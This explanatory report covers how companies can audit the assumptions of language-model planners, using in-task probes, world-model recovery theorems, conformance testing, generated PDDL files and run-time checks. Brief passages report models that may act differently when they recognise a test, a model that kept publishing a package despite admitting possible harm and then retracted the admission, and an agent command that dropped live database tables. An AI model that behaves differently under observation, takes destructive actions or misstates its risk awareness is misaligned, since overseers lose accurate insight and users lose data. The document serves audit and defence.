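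The Sunday test has the same weakness. A model that recognizes the test copy may skip the backup because no real customer can lose an order, or take extra care because it expects someone to grade it. The auditor can make the copy more realistic and compare runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the comparison would miss those runs.

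The model in use may not be the one the auditor tested. Companies often reach a model through an endpoint, a fixed address on a provider's servers, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers can replace the model's weights or safety rules without changing the address. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints (15%). Nearly all involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers the researchers contacted replied that they could not share details.

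The method requests a single token and compares its probability with earlier values. It costs about 14 cents a year, but it works only where the provider reveals these probabilities, and it can't show whether a change affects planning. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes weaken the link between published test results and the system in use. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies test each update before adopting it, as they would with other software. The Sunday task and its control could be part of that test, provided the company learns of the update or can keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

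### Asking questions inside real tasks

An auditor can question the model using the record of a task, rather than relying only on calm interviews. Investigators at Anthropic copied the record of a run up to a chosen point, added a question and collected the model's answer. The company can do the same with records of its own migrations. The model answers with the whole history of the task up to that point in its context, and it gets no warning during the actual job because the question exists only in the copy. If the company has not yet delegated any planning, it can create records by having the model plan real jobs while its staff carry out their own plans.

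The answers depend on when the auditor asks. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published, that figure was close to zero. An auditor who asked only once could have made the model look either well aware of the risk or unaware of it.

Wording also affects the model's answers. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when the investigators described the answer as a private note. When they asked why it was continuing despite an admitted chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. Answers given during a task are still stated assumptions, so the auditor also has to edit the record and check whether the next action changes.

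All this takes a lot of computing. Repeating a question at the same point adds little because the answers tend to agree, so the auditor needs many different points. Three questions at each of 50 points make 150 answers per job. If the record averages 50,000 tokens at those points, the model has to read 7.5 million tokens for a single migration, before any edits or alternative wordings. Someone also has to grade the answers. Anthropic used language models for this and could not check all their judgments by hand. The records may also contain customers' data, which limits who can work with them.

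Real jobs also contain few exceptions. If the usual assumption about the backup is false in one migration out of a hundred, 100 records have a 37% chance of including no such case, and a company that does ten migrations a year would need a decade to collect those records. Adding the sale to the record of an ordinary Sunday migration is quicker. The auditor then has to change every later output that the 40 orders would have affected, such as the order count and the size of the database. Otherwise, the model may respond to the edit instead of the sale.

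## What behaviour can reveal about a world model, and what it cannot

In the tests described so far, an auditor infers a model's assumptions from a limited number of answers and actions. Several theorems concern how much the auditor could learn this way with unlimited time. In these theorems, a world model is a domain model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A PDDL file like the migration example is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

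### A choice between two bets

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest positive result. It proves that any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose the company's backup tool sometimes fails, and `take_backup` produces a current backup 90% of the time. The auditor wants to recover this figure from the agent's choices. Writes are stopped and the backup is out of date. The auditor sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

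- start with `take_backup`, then try the tool 25 times and succeed at most 22 times
- start with `stop_writes`, then try the tool 25 times and succeed more than 22 times.

Between attempts, the agent reopens and closes the shop so that the tool always starts from the same state. The agent can't influence how often the tool works, so it can only pick the likelier outcome, and its opening action shows which one it picked. The auditor then repeats the question with other thresholds *k* in place of 22.

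| Threshold *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 24% | 76% | more than 21 |
| 22 | 46% | 54% | more than 22 |
| 23 | 73% | 27% | at most 23 |

A perfect agent switches bets at 23, so the auditor estimates the probability as 23/25 = 0.92, close to the true 0.90.

The theorem also covers imperfect agents. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, the agent in the example still has to switch at 23, because it needs at least 90% of the best chance and betting on "at most 22" would give it no more than 46/54 = 86%.

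The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each attempt with the backup tool counts as two (getting into position and getting the specified result), and the opening action adds one, so 25 attempts make a depth of 51. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.9, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.18/45), or about 0.063. The error in the example is smaller because the formula covers the worst case.

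With deep enough goals, an auditor can estimate the probabilities to any accuracy, even from an agent that usually fails. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate. If one migration in twenty fails, the same goal depth and agent failure rate allow an error of 0.046, so the estimate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 10%. For outcomes that always or never happen, the error bound is zero as long as the agent's failure rate is below 100%, because an agent that sometimes succeeds can't be relying on something impossible.

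### Tests on small agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned the environment from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.157 on average for the least experienced agents and by 0.034 for the most experienced. The recovery worked even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals.

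Raising the depth from 50 to 600 only reduced the error for the least experienced agents from 0.157 to 0.155, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own ignorance of the environment. These agents planned with a learned table of probabilities, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment shows that choices can reveal such a table if there is one. It is weaker evidence about language models, which don't have an explicit table to plan with.

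The procedure also needs goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be inferred from choices about what to achieve with the next action, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. For example, an agent that wants a current backup immediately should use `take_backup` whether the tool works 90% of the time or 20%, as long as no other action works better. Any such set of choices would also be perfect if all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

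### Agents that vary and see only part of the state

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the whole state. Neither is usually true of a language model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents with a failure rate below 50%. The auditor then has to find out which bet the agent is more likely to take, for instance by asking repeatedly. The guarantee is also weaker, and for the numbers above the largest possible error rises from 0.063 to 0.138.

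For agents that don't vary, Cifuentes also proves that much simpler bets are enough, such as one between a run of successes and a run of failures. With a tool that works 90% of the time, 21 successes in a row are slightly more likely than a single failure on one attempt (10.9% against 10%), but 22 in a row are less likely (9.8%). If a perfect agent bets on the successes when the run is 21 long and on the failure when it is 22, the auditor knows the probability is between 0.897 and 0.901. Such a bet is also easier to describe to a language model than one about 25 attempts.

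The goals have to refer to the real state of the world. If the goal is for the backup *report* to show "current", even a perfect agent may know nothing about backups, because it only has to know about reports.

### Certifying one outcome at a time

Competence on every goal up to a given depth is a demanding requirement. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals get deeper. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of achieving one goal has less than 90% of the best possible chance of achieving it 11 times in a row.

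Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, meaning one outcome of one action in one state. They ask the agent to choose between exactly *k* successes and exactly *k* + 1. If the agent's failure rate on these particular goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ).

For *P* = 0.9, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.023, compared with 0.063 from the earlier theorem. But *n* counts attempts in this proof and sub-goals in the earlier one. With 25 attempts in both, the new bound is still tighter, at 0.035 against 0.063. The second term of the new bound stays at 0.011 however many attempts there are, so the earlier bound is tighter beyond about 700 attempts.

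The certification step takes the true probability as an input. The agent's choices imply a range for the probability, and the algorithm issues a certificate only if the true value lies in that range. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the true value from a simulator or recorded data. A company with records of a thousand backups could use the certificates to find where an agent's choices agree with the records, but not to learn anything new about its systems.

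In a grid with 20 states, agents earned certificates for 34% of the transitions tested at *n* = 50 and a failure rate of 10%, and for 16% at a failure rate of 1%. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the agent has the probability wrong, since a planning error can also prevent certification. In a larger maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed both at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the objects it needed were at uncertified ones. These agents, too, planned with a learned table of probabilities.

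### The world's rules or the agent's beliefs

For the stale-backup mistake, one bet is enough, because reopening the shop either makes the backup out of date or doesn't. All three facts start false. The agent can begin with `resume_writes`, betting that a backup is still current after the shop reopens, or with `stop_writes`, betting that it is out of date.

| Agent | Opening action | Achieves the goal? |
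|---|---|---|
| Knows that the backup goes out of date, and uses this | `stop_writes` | yes |
| Believes that the backup stays current | `resume_writes` | no |
| Knows that the backup goes out of date, but doesn't use this | `resume_writes` | no |

The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers only the agent in the top row, because the other two have a 100% failure rate on this goal. It recovers how the environment really works from an agent already known to be competent. But a company planning an audit doesn't know whether the agent is competent, and it wants to find any false beliefs before they cause a failure.

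Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own beliefs if we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally *according to those beliefs*. An opening `resume_writes` would then expose the stale-backup mistake. But language models sometimes answer every factual question correctly and still choose the wrong action, so an auditor can't take this assumption for granted, and behaviour alone can't distinguish the two lower rows of the table.

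An agent might also open with `stop_writes` out of habit. The auditor can check for this by swapping the opening actions and asking again. An unexpected preference is harder to rule out. *Math for AI safety* notes that an observer has to know the agent's utility, a measure of how much it values each outcome, to infer its world model from its behaviour. An agent that migrates with a stale backup may believe that the backup is current, or it may care little about losing an evening's orders.

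*Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes a related theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which the tester changes the environment instead of the goal. The tester fixes or flips one variable, or hides some information, and tells the agent about the change. An agent that keeps choosing well across enough of these changes must have learned what causes what. This test resembles a counterfactual probe of actions. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanged environment, where an agent may not need to know which of two linked facts causes the other.

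Behavior that looks wrong in one world can look right in another. Lu and colleagues prove that, for an agent that falls short on a set of goals, there is a different world model in which the same choices look competent. The five-step plan, for example, is wrong at this company but safe at one that copies every new order to the backup. Without outside evidence, someone who sees the plan can't tell whether it came from a mistaken agent at this company or a competent agent at the other. Even when a world model does guide an agent, there are limits on how well its past behavior can predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on such predictions.

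The theorems also assume that every state can be reached from every other, so that the agent can repeat an attempt. This excludes many of the actions a company would worry about most, such as deleting a customer's data. The migration domain violates the assumption too, because no action restores the old schema. An auditor can add a reset to a test copy of the systems, but the results then apply to the real systems only if the agent treats an action it can undo as it would treat the real one.

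### Why no finite set of tests is enough by itself

Recordings of legal sequences alone aren't enough to identify a rule system exactly, because they never contradict a guess that also allows illegal sequences. Balogh and Jelasity trace this limit to Gold's 1967 work on learning languages from examples, and it holds even for systems with a finite number of states. It is possible in theory to learn to produce *only* legal sequences, without covering all of them.

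An auditor who can ask about forbidden sequences avoids Gold's limit, but no finite set of tests can prove that an unknown system follows a given set of rules. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that if the longest test has *N* steps, the system could follow the rules for *N* steps and break them afterward. Moore's 1956 paper on experiments with machines gives the example of a combination lock, which opens only after one particular sequence. If the combination has ten steps, with four possible actions at each, there are about a million sequences to try.

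Tests can prove that a system is correct if the auditor knows an upper limit on its number of states. Chow published a method for this in 1978, and Vasilevskii discovered it independently. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) states the guarantee for the basic version, which is that a system gives the right output for all of the infinitely many possible inputs if it passes all the tests and has no more states than the rules it is supposed to follow.

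The migration example shows how much depends on that limit. Suppose the auditor asks a model only whether each action in a sequence is possible. Under the true rules, a system needs three states to answer correctly: writes running, writes stopped with a stale backup, and writes stopped with a current backup. (The schema doesn't affect which actions are possible.) Chow's method then needs 20 sequences to reach each state, try every action there, and check the resulting state with `take_backup` or `migrate`.

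A model with the stale-backup mistake passes all 20 tests. It has a fourth state, in which the shop is open and the backup still counts as current. After `stop_writes`, `take_backup`, `resume_writes`, the tests include only `take_backup` and `migrate`, which both versions of the rules forbid while writes are running. If the auditor allows for one extra state, the method needs 80 sequences, including the five-step plan that exposes the mistake.

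The bound in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) implies that each additional state multiplies the number of tests by the number of actions. One hidden true-or-false fact can double the states from three to six, which takes 1,280 test sequences to check. Two hidden facts take about 5 million sequences, and three take about 88 trillion. A language model's answer can depend on every word of the conversation so far, so an auditor has no good reason to assume a small number of states.

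Vaandrager and Melse assume, more realistically, that every hidden state lies within a few actions of a familiar one, and they prove that Chow's method still works under this assumption. If the hidden states are at most one action away, the same 80 sequences cover systems with up to 13 states. The stale-backup mistake fits the assumption because its extra state is one `resume_writes` away from an ordinary migration, but a combination lock doesn't fit it. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm's guarantee also depends on an assumption about the system, namely that the agent's rules fit a simple PDDL file.

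### How many clean tests are enough

An auditor who can't justify such assumptions can still estimate an error rate from a random sample. Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests, drawn at random from the steps it will have to plan. If its true error rate were 1%, its chance of passing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For *N* tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/*N*.

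An error rate of 1% per step is high for long plans. If errors are independent, a 50-step plan has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one.

| Tests without a failure | Highest error rate per step (95% confidence) | Chance of an error in 50 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. The auditor can also test complete plans. Sixty 50-step plans without an error contain the same 3,000 steps and give the same limit of about 5% per plan. Testing complete plans is usually better because the result doesn't depend on errors at different steps being independent.

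Errors at different steps of a plan often aren't independent. A model that loses track of a backup may get every later step wrong, so its errors cluster in a few plans. With an average error rate of 1% per step, the share of 50-step plans that contain an error could range from 1%, if the bad plans are wrong at every step, to 50%, if no plan has more than one error.

The tests may not be independent either. An auditor who writes ten versions of each of 30 schedules has 300 tests, but if the model nearly always gives the same answer to all ten versions, the 300 tests provide little more evidence than 30 would. The limit is then close to 9.5% instead of 1%. A mistake about a rule makes such matching answers likely, because it affects every test that depends on the rule and no others.

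The calculation also fails if the jobs change after the audit, or if someone looks for inputs that make the model fail, as the chess opponents did. The same is true if a developer adjusts the model until it passes and then reports the same 300 tests. The developer has chosen a model that passes those tests, so a random sample of what it will do would require a fresh set.

### Which properties of a written model tests can supply

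With a written domain model, an auditor can see the rules, check cases and compare versions, and the planner must follow the model. Tests can in principle make an agent's rules visible if the vocabulary includes the relevant facts and the agent acts consistently on its beliefs. The theorems on bets also require that the agent's goals refer to the real state and that it can repeat its attempts. Language models meet these conditions only partly, so a rule recovered by testing them is only a hypothesis.

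Tests can cover every case only if the auditor can put an upper limit on the number of hidden states in the system or on how far those states lie from familiar ones. Otherwise, the tests only estimate the error rate for jobs like those in the sample. That may be enough for a company if its jobs are short and routine and it can run a few thousand tests.

Comparing two versions of a model is easier because the old version's answers can serve as the reference, so the tester doesn't need to know the true rules. One question that they reliably answer differently is enough to prove that the versions differ, but proving that they are the same requires the same assumptions as covering every case.

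No test can ensure that a language model will follow the rules of a task. Even if an auditor recovered a perfect description of those rules from the model's choices, its next plan could still break a rule that it followed in every test.

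## Writing the assumptions down and making the planner use them

A classical planner always follows its file, and a company can take advantage of this even if nobody there can write PDDL. It can have a language model write the domain model, have people and programs check it, and give the checked file to the planner. The language model's assumptions about backups then affect the plans only through lines that an auditor can read. A mistake in the file affects every plan, whereas a language model that plans directly might make the same mistake only some of the time. But the company only has to look in one file to find and correct the mistake.

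### From a description to a working file

Guan and colleagues tried this in May 2023 with GPT-4. They used a household robot with 22 actions and two competition domains with 19 actions between them. The process had five steps:

1. GPT-4 received a plain description of one action at a time and wrote its preconditions and effects in PDDL. It invented the facts it needed, explained each in words, and could reuse them for later actions.
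2. The program VAL checked the syntax, and GPT-4 corrected the errors it reported.
3. The language model translated the file into ordinary language for people who can't read PDDL.
4. People pointed out mistakes in ordinary language, for instance that the robot can't pick up food after mashing it, and GPT-4 edited the file.
5. GPT-4 turned each request into a PDDL goal, and the classical planner Fast Downward searched for a plan.

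The first step ran twice, the second time with the full list of facts from the first run. In the migration domain, the second run would matter if the model described `resume_writes` before `take_backup`. No fact about backups would exist yet, so the model couldn't list the effect on the backup until the second run.

The drafts contained 59 errors. Three were syntax errors, and the rest were factual, mostly missing or wrong preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object with other things stacked on top of it. The household domain had 53 of the 59 errors, about 2.4 per action, compared with 0.3 in the competition domains. Graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors, so the count leaves out any they overlooked.

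GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. With the corrected files, the planner solved 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 Logistics tasks, failing only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks.

### Files written without human help

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) removed the person from the process. The system gives a language model a short description that names the actions but not their preconditions or effects. The model writes the PDDL files, runs a syntax checker and a planner on them, and decides what to revise. It can also call on a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions. The reviewer checks the plan for mistakes without seeing the PDDL.

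The researchers ran the final plans in a simulator with the true rules. The table compares the system with direct planning, in which the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoned in words before writing a plan.

| Domain | Problems | Solved with a generated file | Solved by direct planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Hanoi | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Ring and Peg | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Satellite | 36 | 34 | 20 |
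| All | 106 | 95 (90%) | 79 (75%) |

Two earlier methods of generating PDDL solved 48 and 37 of the problems. Most of the advantage over direct planning comes from Satellite. In Ring and Peg, which the researchers created for the test, the two methods were about equal. Each method ran only once per problem, so small differences mean little.

In nine of the 11 failures, the planner found a plan but the plan didn't work in the simulator. About one in 12 of the planner's plans was therefore wrong, although each was correct according to its file. (One or two of these may be due to the step that translated plans into the simulator's commands, which spoiled about 2% of correct plans in a separate check.)

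The reviewer mattered most in Ring and Peg, where the generated files often let the robot pull a ring out from under another. Without the reviewer, the system solved only 12 of the 30 problems there, and 73 of 106 overall. So the files' accuracy still depends on a language model noticing a missing precondition. Weaker models did much worse. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 56 problems, and Llama 4 Scout solved none.

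### Errors that pass every check

The planner also needs a problem file with the initial state and the goal. Suppose the team writes "We have a backup from last night", and the language model lists `backup_current` among the initial facts. The file passes the syntax check, the planner returns a plan (`stop_writes`, then `migrate`), and VAL confirms that the plan is valid. These programs use only the file, so they can't detect that the backup is missing this morning's orders.

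*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors when the domain file was correct and a language model wrote only the problem file. A file passed if it had valid syntax, used the domain's vocabulary correctly, led to a valid plan and satisfied a language-model critic. GPT-5.5's files for 59 problems in three familiar domains all passed, but four described a different problem from the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 made no such errors in 60 problems.

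For problems involving time and numbers, 98% of GPT-5.5's files passed but only 7% matched the reference. That gap overstates how many files were wrong, because two different files can describe the same task. Still, some files had incomplete starting values or optimized the wrong quantity, and a planner can't detect either error.

The critic was not a reliable safeguard. When the researchers read 24 files themselves, they agreed with its verdict on 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted misrepresented the task, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. *Text2World* (2025) had earlier tested a language model on finding errors in whole domain files. The model was right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

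PDDL also makes an assumed fact look the same as an observed one. A planner treats every listed fact as true and every unlisted fact as false, so a standard file can't express that the backup is *probably* current. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had language models write PDDL for buildings whose room connections they had not yet seen. Some received statistical hints, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. The models wrote likely connections into the file almost as if they were certain. With accurate hints, this cut calls to the language model by about 40%, but plans that relied on assumptions failed more often. An auditor can ask for a note beside each initial fact giving its source, such as a log, the user's request or the model's guess.

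### Choosing between repairs

A bad plan can guide the repair of the file. Suppose the file has the stale-backup mistake, and the company supplies two test plans. The ordinary three-step plan must work, and the five-step plan must fail at `migrate`. Adding `(not (backup_current))` to `resume_writes` satisfies both tests.

But so does adding the same line to `stop_writes`, even though closing the shop doesn't make the backup out of date. The file would then still list the backup as current all evening while orders come in. No migration would go wrong, because the team has to stop writes first. But if the company later added an action that needs a current backup while the shop is open, such as clearing out old records, the planner would allow it when the backup was out of date.

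*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared two ways of choosing a repair, using 12 competition domains with preconditions and effects added or removed at random. One is a symbolic method that looks for the smallest set of changes that satisfies every test plan, without using the meanings of the names. It passes every test by design, but on average it found only 41% of the correct changes.

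The language model GLM 5.2 received only the faulty file and had to infer the intended rules from the names. It found 83% of the correct changes, and its repaired files passed 82% of the tests on average, but only 6% in a domain based on a card game. When the language models also received the test plans, the best average pass rate rose to 92%, but the pass rate for the card game was still 6%.

The researchers recommend combining a language model, which ranks the plausible repairs, with a symbolic method, which makes sure that every test passes. The test domains are public, so the language models may have memorized some of the original files. Names are also a poor guide where a company's rules are unusual.

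### Comparing a program with the world in every case

If the true rules exist as a program, a computer can compare a written model with them case by case. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for programs that a language model wrote after seeing recordings of simulated worlds. In one world, a gripper moves six blocks between three columns. This world has 105,840 possible states and four actions, so there are 423,360 state-action pairs to compare.

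The researchers checked the program used in each of 30 test runs. In 19 runs it matched the simulator on every pair. In the other 11 it was wrong on the same 70,560 pairs, one in six, because it treated a move past the end of the row as taking the gripper round to the other end. In the simulator, the gripper stays put, so the planner's routes relied on a shortcut that didn't exist. The planner succeeded 95% of the time with the exact programs and never with the faulty ones.

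None of the 780 recorded steps included an attempt to move past the end, so the recordings fitted both rules equally well. Later experience didn't reliably correct the error either. In three of the ten series of runs, the program was exact at first, but the language model introduced the error when revising it, and only one of the three recovered. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison after every revision.

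Another world contained lava. In the simulator, entering lava ends the run without a reward, but some programs made it impossible to enter. Five of ten series ended with an inexact program of this kind, yet they scored nearly as well as the exact ones (0.457 against 0.514). Six and colleagues show that the error did little harm because trying to enter lava is never worthwhile under either rule, so the best plans are the same.

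The migration file contains a similar inaccuracy, because a real database would usually run `migrate` without a current backup. This makes no difference while the planner issues every command. But an auditor who took the file literally might conclude that the database blocks migrations without a current backup, when an administrator could still run one by hand. Marking each precondition as either enforced by the system or followed only by the planner helps avoid this confusion.

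Most companies have no exact simulator to compare with, but they can use the planner to look for states that should never occur. For example, an auditor can set the goal "the shop is open and the backup is current". With the correct file, no plan reaches this goal from the usual start, and a planner can prove it by trying every reachable state. With the stale-backup mistake, the planner returns `stop_writes`, `take_backup`, `resume_writes`. The auditor has to know that the state is impossible, but doesn't have to suspect any particular line of the file.

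### How well people read the file

Generated files contain errors that are easy to miss. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that models often swapped the two blocks in the preconditions for stacking one on the other. Some also left out the effect that lifting a block uncovers the one beneath it. When an effect is missing, the remaining lines still look correct.

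There is little evidence on how many such errors people catch. Strobel and Kirsch (2020), in *MyPDDL*, tested an editor that colours the parts of a PDDL file by their function. People who used the colouring found 36% more errors than people who didn't. *Planning in the Wild* (2015) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which eight newcomers to planning took a half-hour tutorial and then had six minutes to find the 17 errors in each 54-line file.

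People without colouring missed at least about a quarter of the errors, since those with it found 1.36 times as many (1 − 1/1.36 = 26%). But the participants were beginners in a hurry, and colouring mainly helps with slips that a syntax checker would find anyway. No published experiment seems to measure how often experienced readers overlook a missing effect.

A translation into ordinary language doesn't necessarily help, because it leaves out the same effects as the file. A simple program could instead list what the faulty `resume_writes` does to every fact:

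- writes: no longer stopped
- backup: still current if it was current before
- schema: unchanged.

The second line states the mistake explicitly, and a database administrator who has never seen PDDL could object to it. The migration domain needs only 12 such lines. A domain with ten actions and 100 facts would need up to a thousand, and readers would probably stop paying attention.

### Conditions that nobody listed

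Even a perfect reader could approve an incomplete file, because someone can always think of another condition to add. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, but it also must not leak, and there are always more conditions. For `migrate`, the disk may be full, a password may have expired, or another program may have locked the table.

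McCarthy proposed letting a reasoning program assume that the obstacles it knows about are the only ones, and withdraw its conclusion when it learns of another. A PDDL planner makes the same assumption, since it treats the listed preconditions as sufficient, but it can't withdraw a conclusion because of an obstacle that its vocabulary lacks. For example, a log entry saying that the disk is 99% full has no effect on a planner whose file doesn't mention disks. A language model reading the same log might well notice the problem, so it makes sense to have one review the planner's plan and the current logs, and suggest reasons why the plan might fail today.

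Missing vocabulary causes failures in practice. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that builds PDDL domains from robot demonstrations. A third of its planning failures came from a domain that lacked a necessary action or fact. Just over half would have happened even with a better-written domain file, because objects were misidentified or misplaced and the planner started from the wrong initial state.

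### Letting code apply the rules

A company can put part of the decision into code without writing a full domain model. For the migration, the rules for choosing the next action fit in a few lines:

```
if not writes_stopped:   stop_writes
elif not backup_current: take_backup
else:                    migrate
```

A language model answers the two factual questions, and the code picks the action. Li and colleagues tested this arrangement on situations they had constructed, where four ordered rules determined the right action.

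| Model | Chooses the action itself | Chooses after seeing its own factual answers | Code applies the rules to its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 96% | 98.7% |
| Clef-27B | 59% | 75% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 77% | 96.5% |

Clef gained the most because it read the facts almost perfectly but was poor at applying the rules. When code applies the rules, the auditor only has to test the factual answers. A wrong answer about the backup would still cause a wrong migration, so the company should use measurements where it can, such as the times of the last backup and the last order.

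The method requires rules that someone can state. No short list of rules would have supplied the sub-goals that JEV lacked in the household game.

### Checks at the moment of action

A run-time precondition check tests the real systems just before an action and blocks the action if a precondition is false. In the Prisma case from July 2026, checking that the shadow database's address differed from the live database's would have stopped the command before it dropped any tables.

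The check has to be in the program that carries out the action, because the language model can skip a check that is only an instruction. The model must also have no other way to perform the action, such as using a password to send commands directly to the database.

The order of the checks matters too. If the program checks the backup while the shop is open, a customer may then place an order that the backup doesn't include. The program should confirm that writes have stopped, then check the backup, and keep writes stopped until the migration is finished.

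Checking effects after each step helps with the qualification problem. Suppose the disk fills up during `take_backup` but the backup tool reports success. Comparing the backup with the database reveals the failure, even if nobody listed disk space as a precondition. If an action can't be undone, though, this check may come too late.

A check can stop a bad plan but doesn't supply a good one. If it blocks the five-step plan at midnight, the shop is closed and the migration hasn't happened. The company needs a fallback, such as taking a new backup and trying again. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote plans and VAL reported unmet preconditions from the corrected file, up to eight times per task. GPT-4 solved 48% of the household tasks and 33% of those in Logistics this way, far fewer than the classical planner did with the same files. It often repeated a plan that VAL had already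 rejected. Current models would probably do this less.

### Which tasks are worth a file

Suppose it takes 20 hours to write and check the migration file, and half an hour to check one plan by hand. The file would then have to replace 40 manual checks to make up for the time spent on it, which would take the small company four years at ten migrations a year. A company that manages thousands of customers' databases would get there within days. For the small company, a check on the backup's age is probably a better use of time, since it might take an afternoon to write and prevents the most damaging mistake.

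Computing costs are less of an obstacle, because a company could write one domain file and reuse it. The system by Laule and colleagues wrote a new file for each problem and used about 206,000 tokens per problem, 20 times as many as direct planning.

Some requirements are hard to put in a file. In the household tests, Guan and colleagues included requests such as bringing a fork before a plate, which the existing facts couldn't express. GPT-4's own plans followed the requested order every time, even when they failed for other reasons. The classical planner sometimes did possible but odd things, such as putting a knife on a toaster. Preventing this with rules would mean writing down many preferences that people don't normally state.

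A coding agent is an even harder case, because any command it can type is an action, and nobody can write preconditions for all of them. A company can list the few commands that destroy data or can't be undone, write preconditions for those, and have a program check them before each one runs. The language model can still plan everything else freely, but its assumptions about those steps stay unwritten.
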